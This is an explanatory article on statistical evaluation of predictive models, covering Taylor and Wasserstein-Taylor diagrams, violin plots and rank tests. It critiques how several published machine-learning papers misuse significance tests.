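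When a model can be run many times, the spread of its runs also indicates the uncertainty. Taylor plotted six runs of one climate model and found that their points lay close together, so he concluded that most of the differences between the 28 models were probably real. The spread between runs reflects chance variation in the simulations but not errors in the observations. A second set of Indian rainfall observations had a correlation of 0.997 with the first but a noticeably smaller seasonal swing, so using it as the reference would have increased every model's normalised standard deviation. Here, disagreement between the observations was a greater limit on a model's score than variation between runs.

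### The Wasserstein-Taylor diagram

An ordinary Taylor diagram needs forecasts and observations in matching pairs, so a forecast with the right values at the wrong times scores poorly. Chen and colleagues proposed a version that compares only the distributions of forecasts and observations. The researcher sorts each set from lowest to highest, then pairs the lowest forecast with the lowest observation, and so on. The correlation between the sorted lists is the quantile correlation, and their centred RMSE is the centred 2-Wasserstein distance. Sorting does not change either standard deviation, and the law of cosines still holds, so the diagram keeps the same layout.

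If the lists have different lengths, for example because some observations are missing, the researcher compares their quantiles instead. The researcher can also compare the quantiles of the observations with those of a theoretical distribution. Chen and colleagues fitted ten distributions to 11 years of hourly wind speeds from a tower near Boulder, Colorado. The observed standard deviation was 3.47, and the two closest distributions were at distances of 0.10 and 0.22 from the observations. An ordinary Taylor diagram can't be used for this comparison, because a distribution has no hourly values to match with the observations.

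For equally long lists, the quantile correlation is the highest correlation that any reordering of the values could produce. A model's point therefore never lies further from the reference than it does on the ordinary diagram. The cloud example shows how much closer it can come:

| Model | Ordinary distance | Quantile correlation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 5.09 | 0.953 | 2.79 |
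| Regional EBM | 6.51 | 0.869 | 4.65 |
| Whole-map EBM | 6.75 | 0.677 | 5.80 |
| Linear regression | 7.00 | 0.502 | 6.94 |

The models rank in the same order on both diagrams, but the gap between the two EBMs grows from 0.24 to 1.16. Chen and colleagues see the larger gap as an advantage for anyone choosing between interpretable models. However, a larger gap is not necessarily more reliable. They give no intervals, and their data cover 6,552 consecutive hours at a single site, from January to September 2022. Neighbouring hours are unlikely to be independent, and the data provide little evidence about other places or years.

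The two distances also differ in that the Wasserstein distance ignores which hour each estimate belongs to. Randomly shuffling the neural network's estimates among the hours would make them useless as forecasts but would not move their point on the Wasserstein-Taylor diagram. The diagram therefore suits long climate simulations, which cannot be expected to match the weather of particular days. For forecasts of particular days, it should accompany the ordinary diagram, not replace it. Like the ordinary diagram, it ignores bias because it centres the data.

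### How a violin plot is made

In *Violin Plots*, Hintze and Nelson (1998) combined the box plot, which marks the median and the middle half of the values, with the density trace, a smoothed histogram. They placed the trace on both sides of a narrow box plot, and one of the first results looked like a violin.

Their density trace measures how crowded the values are near each point *x*:

d(x) = (number of values within h/2 of x) / (n × h)

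Here *n* is the number of values and *h* is the width of the interval. With 20 scores and *h* = 0.5, a point with four scores inside its interval has a density of 4/(20 × 0.5), or 0.4. The software repeats this calculation at many closely spaced points and joins the results.

MedCalc's *Violin plots*, from the documentation of a statistics program, describes a smoother method, the Gaussian kernel density estimate. It puts a small bell curve on each value and adds the curves together:

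f(x) = 1/(nh) × Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

*K* is the standard normal density, and *h*, now called the bandwidth, is the standard deviation of each small curve. MedCalc sets it to

h = 0.9 × min(standard deviation, IQR/1.34) × n^(−1/5)

where IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data.

A violin plot can show more than one peak, which a box plot cannot. Hintze and Nelson drew 10,000 values from each of a two-peaked, a flat and a normal distribution, all with the same median and interquartile range. The box plots of the two-peaked and flat distributions were indistinguishable, but their violins clearly differed.

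A violin plot's shape depends on its bandwidth. *Teru Teru Bōzu* (2023), a paper on plots that combine a density with the individual points, explains that too wide a bandwidth smooths away real features such as gaps, while too narrow a one creates spikes that come only from chance. Default settings can mislead even with plenty of data. In *Analyzing the Fine Structure of Distributions* (2019), violins from the Python package seaborn suggested several peaks in data that came from a flat distribution. In another data set, all values lay between 1,800 and 6,000, but the violin extended beyond both limits.

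### A smooth shape from five folds

Software will draw a violin from only a few values, but one unusual value and the software's default bandwidth can then determine its shape. Suppose a model's accuracy on five cross-validation folds is 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.90. MedCalc's rule gives a bandwidth of 0.010, and the violin has two separate bulges, as if the model behaved in two distinct ways. Scott's rule, seaborn's default, multiplies the standard deviation by *n*^(−1/5). It gives a bandwidth of 0.029, and the violin has one bulge with a long upper tail.

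Hintze and Nelson warned that with small samples, a wide interval "gives the illusion of knowing the shape of the distribution". Their rule of thumb is that a density trace works reasonably well with at least 30 observations. *The bixplot* (Montalcini and Rousseeuw, 2025) describes a plot that shows clusters in the data. By default, its program does not search for more than one cluster when there are fewer than 30 values. The program also marks each value with a short line inside the violin, so readers can see how few there are.

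A violin's size does not usually show the sample size. Hintze and Nelson gave all violins the same maximum width, and MedCalc gives them all the same area, so a violin of five fold scores can look as substantial as one of 5,000 hourly errors. Copying the six-site table 16 times would leave Hintze and Nelson's violins unchanged if *h* stayed the same share of the range. For five or ten scores, plotting the individual values is better. Printing *n* under each violin helps at any sample size.

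### Predictions, errors and site scores

Two violin plots in the same paper may show quite different things, depending on which values the researcher put into them.

Comparing a violin plot of a model's predictions with one of the observations shows whether the model produces the right range of values. Like the Wasserstein-Taylor diagram, the violin plot does not show timing, so a model that forecasts high water on dry days and low water during floods can have exactly the same violin as the observations.

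A violin plot of errors, meaning forecast minus observation, depends on timing. If its centre is above zero, the model usually forecasts too high, and if the violin is wide, the errors vary a lot. Two models with equally large typical errors can have different violins because of bias, with one running slightly high and the other slightly low, so absolute errors are better for comparing accuracy. If the plot pools many sites, a few difficult ones may produce most of the long tails, and a reader cannot tell whether a model is slightly bad everywhere or very bad in one place.

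A violin of per-site scores has one value, such as the RMSE, for each site. It comes closest to the score table that the rank tests use and is the right choice for a claim about new sites, but it has the fewest values of any of the violins. The Miami River study covered about 70,000 station-hours but would give only four site scores for each model. The violin of errors looks detailed and precise, but it gives little information about how a model would perform at a fifth site.

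### The six-site example: restoring the pairs

Model C has the highest error at all six sites, but violin plots of the site scores would hardly show it. With the bandwidth set by Scott's rule, the violins of models A and C share about 97 per cent of their area. The median errors are 3.5 for A, 3.6 for B and 3.7 for C, on an axis that must cover errors from 1 to more than 6. By default, seaborn extends each violin two bandwidths below the lowest value, so A's would reach down to about −1.7, although an RMSE cannot be negative.

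The violins overlap because each uses only one column of the score table. Moving C's six errors to different sites would not change its violin. If their order were reversed, so that C had an error of 6.2 at site 1 and 1.2 at site 6, A and C would each have the lower error at three sites, but the plot would look the same. The Kruskal-Wallis test did not detect C's disadvantage for the same reason.

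Subtracting one model's error from another's at each site restores the pairing. In this dot plot, each dot is a site:

| Difference in RMSE | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | ● | | ●●●●● | |
| C minus B | | | ●●●●● | ● |
| C minus A | | | ● | ●●●●● |

Both rows for model C have all their dots to the right of zero, so C is worse than each rival at every site. The row for B and A shows five wins for A and one for B, all by the same margin. The plot therefore shows, in the units of the forecast, the information that the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test use. A critical difference diagram shows mean ranks, not the size of the errors.

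Dots are better than violins for so few differences. MedCalc's bandwidth rule would fail for C minus A because five of the six values are the same, which makes both the interquartile range and the bandwidth zero.

Drawing a line for each site that connects its scores across the models also preserves the pairing. This works well when the differences between models are about as large as the differences between sites. In the six-site example, the lines would look almost flat, because the axis has to span the whole range of errors.

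The researcher also has to choose between plotting differences and plotting ratios. C's RMSE is 0.2 higher than A's at site 1 and 0.1 higher at site 6, but the first is an increase of 20 per cent and the second is less than 2 per cent. If errors grow with river size, plotting ratios on a logarithmic scale gives small rivers the same weight as large ones.

### What violins can do for a test

With enough values, violin plots can help a researcher choose a test and interpret its result. If the violins of several independent groups have clearly different shapes or spreads, a significant Kruskal-Wallis test does not show that the medians differ. For paired scores, the useful plot is a violin of the differences, because a long tail on one side would violate the symmetry that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test assumes.

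If a model sometimes fails, as XLM-RoBERTa did in Eve and colleagues' experiment, a violin plot of many runs can show the failures as a second bulge. A researcher would then know that the mean differs from the typical result, and could report how often the model fails.

Such a bulge needs checking, because the bandwidth might have caused it. Montalcini and Rousseeuw use Hartigans' dip test, which measures how far the data are from the closest distribution with a single peak. If the test rejects a single peak at the 0.01 level, their program looks for clusters and draws a separate box plot for each. They point out that the ordinary box plot inside a violin describes such data badly. If half of a model's runs score about 0.6 and half about 0.9, the median may fall at 0.75, which is far from every run's score.

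A violin plot cannot show whether its values are independent. Fifty scores from repeated cross-validation may form a smooth, symmetric shape even though the models were trained on overlapping data.

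## How published papers use the tests and diagrams

For his 2006 article, Demšar looked at papers accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning between 1999 and 2003 that compared at least two classifiers on more than one data set. Each year, between about a quarter and a half of them used some procedure to compare the classifiers over all the data sets. The significance tests were nearly always *t*-tests on pairs of classifiers, and only a few papers a year corrected for the number of pairs.

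Two works from 2026 give a more recent picture, although neither counts tests as Demšar did. Oh searched the abstracts of papers accepted at six large AI conferences for "state of the art" and its variants. The share of abstracts containing the phrase fell slightly, from 33 per cent in 2021 (2,863 of 8,576) to 29 per cent in 2025 (5,974 of 20,610), while the number doubled. Not all of these abstracts claim a state-of-the-art result, since some may use the phrase for a rival method.

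Oh then checked how much evidence supports the rankings on ten public leaderboards. For each pair among the top models (up to 20 per leaderboard), he took the one with the better mean score as the winner and applied three checks:

- **Effect size:** the mean difference between the two models, divided by the standard deviation of the differences, must exceed 0.2.
- **Win rate:** the winner must have the better score on more than 60 per cent of the rows.
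- **Breakdown point:** reversing the order of the means must require removing more than 20 per cent of the rows.

Of about 1,700 pairs, 52 per cent failed at least one check. The table shows six of the leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Rows | Pairs with Wilcoxon *p* < 0.05 | Pairs that fail at least one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (language models) | 57 | 75% | 39% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 49% | 44% |
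| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 9% | 46% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 36% | 54% |
| TabArena, two-class problems | 30 | 44% | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error (forecasting) | 72 | 65% | 75% |

Most pairs in the last row differ significantly, yet most also fail a check, partly because the mean squared error depends heavily on a few data sets with very large errors, while the Wilcoxon test limits their influence. The winner by mean score had the better score on only 54 per cent of the rows on average. The rows are also not independent, because Oh counts each forecast horizon of TSFM-Bench's 21 data sets as a separate row, so the Wilcoxon tests probably overstate the evidence.

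The checks measure how lopsided a result is, but not how much chance could have affected it. In the six-site example, model A's lead over model B has an effect size of 0.82 and a win rate of 83 per cent, and reversing it requires removing four of the six sites. A passes all three checks easily, yet the sign test gives *p* = 0.22. A short table therefore also needs a test or an interval. Oh asks authors to match their wording to their results, for example by writing "ranks first on this benchmark" and giving the win rate, but does not propose the checks as a requirement for publication.

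*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 that criticise evaluation methods, mostly in language processing. It sorts the criticisms into 22 kinds, two of which concern significance tests. One covers threats to the reliability of tests, such as dependent data and uncorrected comparisons, and the other covers choices such as the significance threshold and the sample size. None of the 80 papers from 2022 to 2024 raised either, while the share of papers about reproducibility rose from 1.7 per cent before 2022 to 15 per cent in those years. Because the review covers only a selection of the literature, the gap shows that the topic became less prominent, but work on it may have continued.

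Dhar and colleagues also compared their list with the checklists that authors complete for two major venues, the ACL language-processing conferences and NeurIPS. Both cover the reliability of statistical tests, but neither has an item on thresholds or power. Including an item on a checklist also doesn't show that authors answer it well.

These surveys do not show whether the tests in published papers are sound. The five papers below illustrate mistakes and good practice, but they are not a random sample, so they do not show how common either is.

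### One score for each model

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Research on intelligent decision support systems for oil and gas exploration*, used machine learning to fill gaps in well logs, which record the properties of rock along a borehole. They proposed an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, with a search algorithm to choose its settings. To compare it with four other models, they ran a Kruskal-Wallis test on five RMSE values, one for each model. They obtained *H* = 4.0 and concluded that at least one model was statistically more accurate than the others.

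With one score per model, *H* cannot have any other value. The number of scores *N* equals the number of models *k*, and each model's rank sum is simply its rank. Whatever the order of the models, the ranks are the numbers from 1 to *k*, and their squares add up to *k*(*k* + 1)(2*k* + 1)/6. Putting this into the formula for *H* gives

H = 12 / (k(k + 1)) × k(k + 1)(2k + 1)/6 − 3(k + 1)

= 2(2k + 1) − 3(k + 1)

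= k − 1

With only one score per model, the test has no measure of noise, and *H* is always 4 for five models. The chi-squared approximation gives *p* = 0.41, but it is not valid for groups this small. The exact *p*-value is 1 because all 120 possible orders of the models give the same *H*. Adding models does not help, since the approximate *p*-value is 0.32 for two models and 0.44 for ten.

The table of ranks in the paper happens to confirm this:

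| Model | RMSE | Printed rank | Rank with lowest RMSE first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed LSTM | 0.009 | 5 | 1 |
| ARIMA-LSTM | 0.016 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.017 | 2 | 3 |
| ANFIS (fuzzy logic and a neural network) | 0.019 | 3 | 4 |
| Simple neural network | 0.020 | 4 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues write that a smaller RMSE gets a higher rank. The proposed model's rank of 5 follows this rule, but among the other four models, a smaller RMSE gets a lower rank. This doesn't change *H*, which is 4.0 for any order of the ranks.

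The proposed model may well be the best of the five, since its RMSE is little more than half the runner-up's. Wang and colleagues also had the data to test this properly, because they could have calculated each model's RMSE separately for each of the 50 wells in their test set. With five models and the 50 wells as blocks, the Nemenyi critical difference would be 0.86 ranks.

The Taylor diagram in the same paper has a different problem. The text gives the standard deviation of each model's predictions, divided by that of the observations, and its correlation with them. These figures match two columns of an earlier table of errors:

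| Model | RMSE divided by the proposed model's | Standard deviation in the Taylor diagram | "Accuracy" in the earlier table | Correlation in the Taylor diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed LSTM | 1.00 | 1 | 0.932 | 0.932 |
| ARIMA-LSTM | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.89 | 1.89 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| ANFIS | 2.11 | 2.11 | 0.711 | 0.71 |
| Simple neural network | 2.22 | 2.22 | 0.709 | 0.71 |

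The diagram therefore seems to plot RMSE ratios instead of standard deviations. If so, the proposed model sits at exactly 1 because the calculation divides its RMSE by itself, not because its predictions vary as much as the observations.

Another score in the paper supports this reading. The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the observations. The law of cosines behind the Taylor diagram implies that a model with a correlation of 0.811 and a standard deviation of 1.78 has an efficiency of at most −0.28, but the paper gives 0.787 for ARIMA-LSTM. Readers can run this check on any Taylor diagram published with a table of errors.

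Wang and colleagues also used Wilcoxon rank-sum tests to compare the proposed model with six other versions of the LSTM. Four of the six *p*-values are below 0.05, but only one, 0.0067, remains significant after Holm's correction. The largest, 0.12, is for the plain LSTM, which had by far the worst test RMSE (0.112, against 0.025 for the proposed model). The version with the closest RMSE, 0.041, has a *p*-value of 0.022. In describing these tests, Wang and colleagues do not state which values they used, so readers cannot tell why the largest difference in RMSE has the largest *p*-value.

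### Testing predictions against measurements

Some papers use the Kruskal-Wallis test to compare one model's predictions with the measurements, and treat a large *p*-value as a sign of accuracy. *Prediction of Poisson’s ratio for a petroleum engineering application* (Alakbari, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) does this for Poisson's ratio, which describes how much rock bulges sideways when squeezed. Engineers use it to estimate the pressure that will fracture the rock around a well. The proposed Gaussian process regression model had *p* = 0.808, and the paper marks the null hypothesis as accepted. Seven earlier models had *p*-values below 10⁻²⁴. Alakbari and colleagues write that a value above 0.05 will "prove good agreement" between predictions and measurements.

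The test cannot show this because it does not use the pairing between predictions and measurements. If we shuffle the predictions among the cases, each group still contains the same values, so the rank sums, *H* and *p* do not change.

Here are six invented measurements and the predictions of three models:

| Case | Measured | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 61 | 35 |
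| 2 | 20 | 21 | 51 | 35 |
| 3 | 30 | 31 | 41 | 35 |
| 4 | 40 | 41 | 31 | 35 |
| 5 | 50 | 51 | 21 | 35 |
| 6 | 60 | 61 | 11 | 35 |
| RMSE | | 1.0 | 34.2 | 17.1 |
| Kruskal-Wallis *p* | | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Model P is almost perfect. Model Q makes the same predictions in reverse order, so it predicts high values when the true ones are low. Its *p*-value is still the same as P's. Model R predicts 35 every time and gets the highest possible *p*-value, because 35 lies in the middle of the measurements.

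A small *p*-value is not a reliable sign of poor predictions either. It shows that the predictions and measurements have different distributions, often because the predictions run too high or too low. Four of the seven models that Alakbari and colleagues rejected have a correlation of 0.939 with the measurements, compared with 0.97 for the proposed model. If these four models are mainly off by a constant amount or a wrong scale, simple recalibration might correct much of the error.

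Other results in the paper give much better evidence for the proposed model. Its average absolute error on the test data is 2.73 per cent, while the earlier models' errors range from 10.65 to 127.1 per cent. The paper's violin plots show errors case by case, so shuffling the predictions would change them, and the proposed model's violin is narrow and centred near zero. Alakbari and colleagues also used the predictions to calculate the fracture pressure at a depth of 20,000 feet. The error was more than 200 psi in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 87 per cent for the earlier models. That is a large improvement, but it also shows that a model can pass the Kruskal-Wallis test even when about a quarter of its results have errors large enough to matter to engineers.

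The test set has 338 records, but the number used in the statistical test is uncertain. Two groups of 338 untied values cannot give a *p*-value below about 4 × 10⁻¹¹², even if every value in one group is higher than every value in the other. The smallest *p*-value in the paper's table is 3 × 10⁻¹²², so unless many values were tied, the statistical test probably included records used to train the model. The researchers also split the records at random, so records from the same source could end up in both the training and test sets. The results therefore give little evidence about rock in a new region.

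Orhan (2024), in *Predicting deep well pump performance with machine learning methods*, uses the test in the same way but states the null hypothesis confusingly. Orhan trained seven models on 54 measurements of a pump's efficiency, once with five input variables and once with three. The text gives the usual null hypothesis, that all the data come from a single population, but the note below the results table gives the opposite: "There are differences between mean predicted and measurement values". The table marks this hypothesis as rejected for all 14 comparisons, with *p*-values from 0.15 to 0.63.

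None of these *p*-values is low enough to reject the usual null hypothesis. They also cannot be used to reject the hypothesis in the table's note, because the Kruskal-Wallis test calculates *p* by assuming no differences. Orhan concludes that the predictions have the same mean as the measurements, which is the common mistake of treating a failure to reject as proof of equality.

The *p*-values have almost no relation to the models' accuracy. *R*² measures how much of the variation in efficiency a model explains, and 1 is perfect:

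| Model | *R*², five inputs | *p*, five inputs | *R*², three inputs | *p*, three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.995 | 0.249 | 0.996 | 0.333 |
| Support vector machine | 0.987 | 0.501 | 0.988 | 0.523 |
| Lasso regression | 0.985 | 0.162 | 0.977 | 0.359 |
| Linear regression | 0.976 | 0.207 | 0.971 | 0.180 |
| Decision tree | 0.960 | 0.155 | 0.981 | 0.150 |
| Ridge regression | 0.901 | 0.208 | 0.862 | 0.383 |
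| Random forest | 0.835 | 0.633 | 0.964 | 0.169 |

With five inputs, the random forest is the least accurate model and has the highest *p*-value. The rank correlation between *R*² and *p* is −0.04 with five inputs and 0.07 with three.

The neural network's *p*-values are also surprisingly low. Its RMSE is 0.13 percentage points, and the regression results imply that the measured efficiencies have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Predictions this close to the measurements should give a *p*-value well above 0.5, so the test may have compared something other than the predictions and measurements for the same cases.

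The test also has little power here. If Orhan held back 30 per cent of the data for testing, which the paper calls typical, each group would have about 16 values. The test would then miss a bias of half a standard deviation in about seven in ten studies. Orhan cites three papers from 2023, on rainfall, drought and evaporation, that also compared predictions with measurements this way, so researchers seem to be picking up the method from papers they cite.

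Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that predictions have no important bias. They first choose the largest acceptable bias, such as 0.5 percentage points of efficiency. The null hypothesis is that the true bias is at least that large in either direction. To reject it at the 0.05 level, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the mean of prediction minus measurement must lie entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. The test uses the matched pairs but addresses only bias. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so the paper still needs to report RMSE or a similar measure.

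### Models that share folds or data sets

Kim's (2026) thesis, *Interpretable temporal fusion network of multi- and multi-class arrhythmia classification*, proposes a neural network that finds abnormal heart rhythms in electrocardiograms and marks where each one starts and ends. Kim scored it and four other networks by five-fold cross-validation on three public databases, then compared their scores with Kruskal-Wallis tests, followed by pairwise Wilcoxon tests with the least-significant-difference method.

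That is Fisher's method, which makes no correction for the number of pairs and is too lenient for five models. If one of the five networks were clearly better and the other four equal, the chance of at least one false difference among those four would be about 20 per cent. If the networks used the same folds, the Kruskal-Wallis test ignored the blocks, which reduces power, and treated scores from overlapping training sets as independent, which makes false differences more likely.

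The published means and standard deviations allow a rough check of how much this matters. The score is the F1-score, which combines the share of true events that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The figures below measure how well each network marks the duration of the rhythms:

| Database | Proposed network | Closest earlier design (TCN-LinkNet) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
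| MITDB | 96.45 ± 1.67 | 88.70 ± 2.65 | 7.75 |
| AFDB | 97.57 ± 1.11 | 96.73 ± 1.90 | 0.84 |

If the two networks' fold scores vary independently, the corrected *t*-test for cross-validation gives *p* = 0.02 for the difference on MITDB and about 0.6 for the difference on AFDB. The fold-by-fold scores might give a smaller *p*-value if both networks scored low on the same folds. The advantage on MITDB is likely real, but the evidence for one on AFDB is weak.

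The thesis's tables are inconsistent for the third database, MADB. UNet, a widely used network, scores 92.50 overall against 86.16 for the proposed network, but the proposed network scores higher than UNet in each of the eight classes. One of these figures is probably a misprint, and readers cannot tell which without the fold scores.

Kim also tested how well the networks transfer to new patients. The networks trained on MITDB scored much lower on AFDB, with 36.29 for the proposed network and 32.82 for TCN-LinkNet. The classes differ, so the comparison is not exact, but it is better evidence about use in a new hospital than any test on the five folds.

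The tests of computing time show the opposite mistake. The proposed network took 0.50 seconds to process a batch of data and TCN-LinkNet took 0.22, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The post-hoc test gave *p* = 0.07, and Kim describes the two as not statistically different, although the proposed network took more than twice as long. For practical use, the important figure is the time it needs to analyse a 24-hour recording, which is only about 74 seconds and can be judged without a significance test.

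The thesis's table of test results does not give the number of these timings, but the test must have used at least 29, because *H* is 27.98 and eta-squared, *H*/(*N* − 1), cannot exceed 1. That is more than one timing for each model and fold.

In *A comprehensive study of machine learning techniques for log-based anomaly detection*, Ali, Boufaied and colleagues (2025) compared eight techniques that look for signs of faults in software logs, using seven public data sets. Five are supervised, meaning they learn from both normal and faulty examples, and three are semi-supervised and learn mainly from normal ones. The study concluded that traditional and deep supervised techniques have similar accuracy, and that semi-supervised techniques are significantly worse.

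A table with one score per technique and data set would have only seven blocks, which limits the power of any test. With eight techniques, the Nemenyi critical difference is 3.97 ranks, and the largest possible gap is 7. The smallest *p*-value that a signed-rank test can give with seven data sets is 0.016, or 0.44 after a Bonferroni correction for the 28 pairs, so no pair could be significant. A pair could reach 0.05 after the correction only with at least 11 data sets.

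The two main conclusions need different evidence. To compare supervised and semi-supervised techniques, the researcher can average the scores within each family on every data set and run one signed-rank test on the seven differences. If the supervised family does better on all seven, *p* is 0.016, and no correction is needed provided the researcher planned this comparison in advance. To conclude that traditional and deep techniques are similar, the researcher needs a region of practical equivalence, because a non-significant result on seven data sets is not enough.

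Ali and colleagues also measured training time, prediction time and how much each technique's results depend on its settings. They found that random forests, which combine many decision trees, could be a better practical choice than deep learning. That recommendation depends less on small differences in accuracy, because a simpler technique is preferable even if it is only about as accurate.

### What a paper needs to state

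Readers could check most of the tests above from a few sentences and a table. A paper that reports a significance test should state:

- what each row of the score table stands for, how many rows entered the test, and whether any share training data, patients, sites or times;
- whether every model has a score in every row, and whether the test used that pairing;
- the null hypothesis in words, the exact name of the test, the statistic and the *p*-value;
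- how many comparisons the researchers made, including those they do not report, and which correction they used;
- the size of each important difference in the units of the score, with an interval;
- the smallest difference that would matter in practice, if the paper claims that two models are equivalent;
- the complete score table, so that readers can run a different test.
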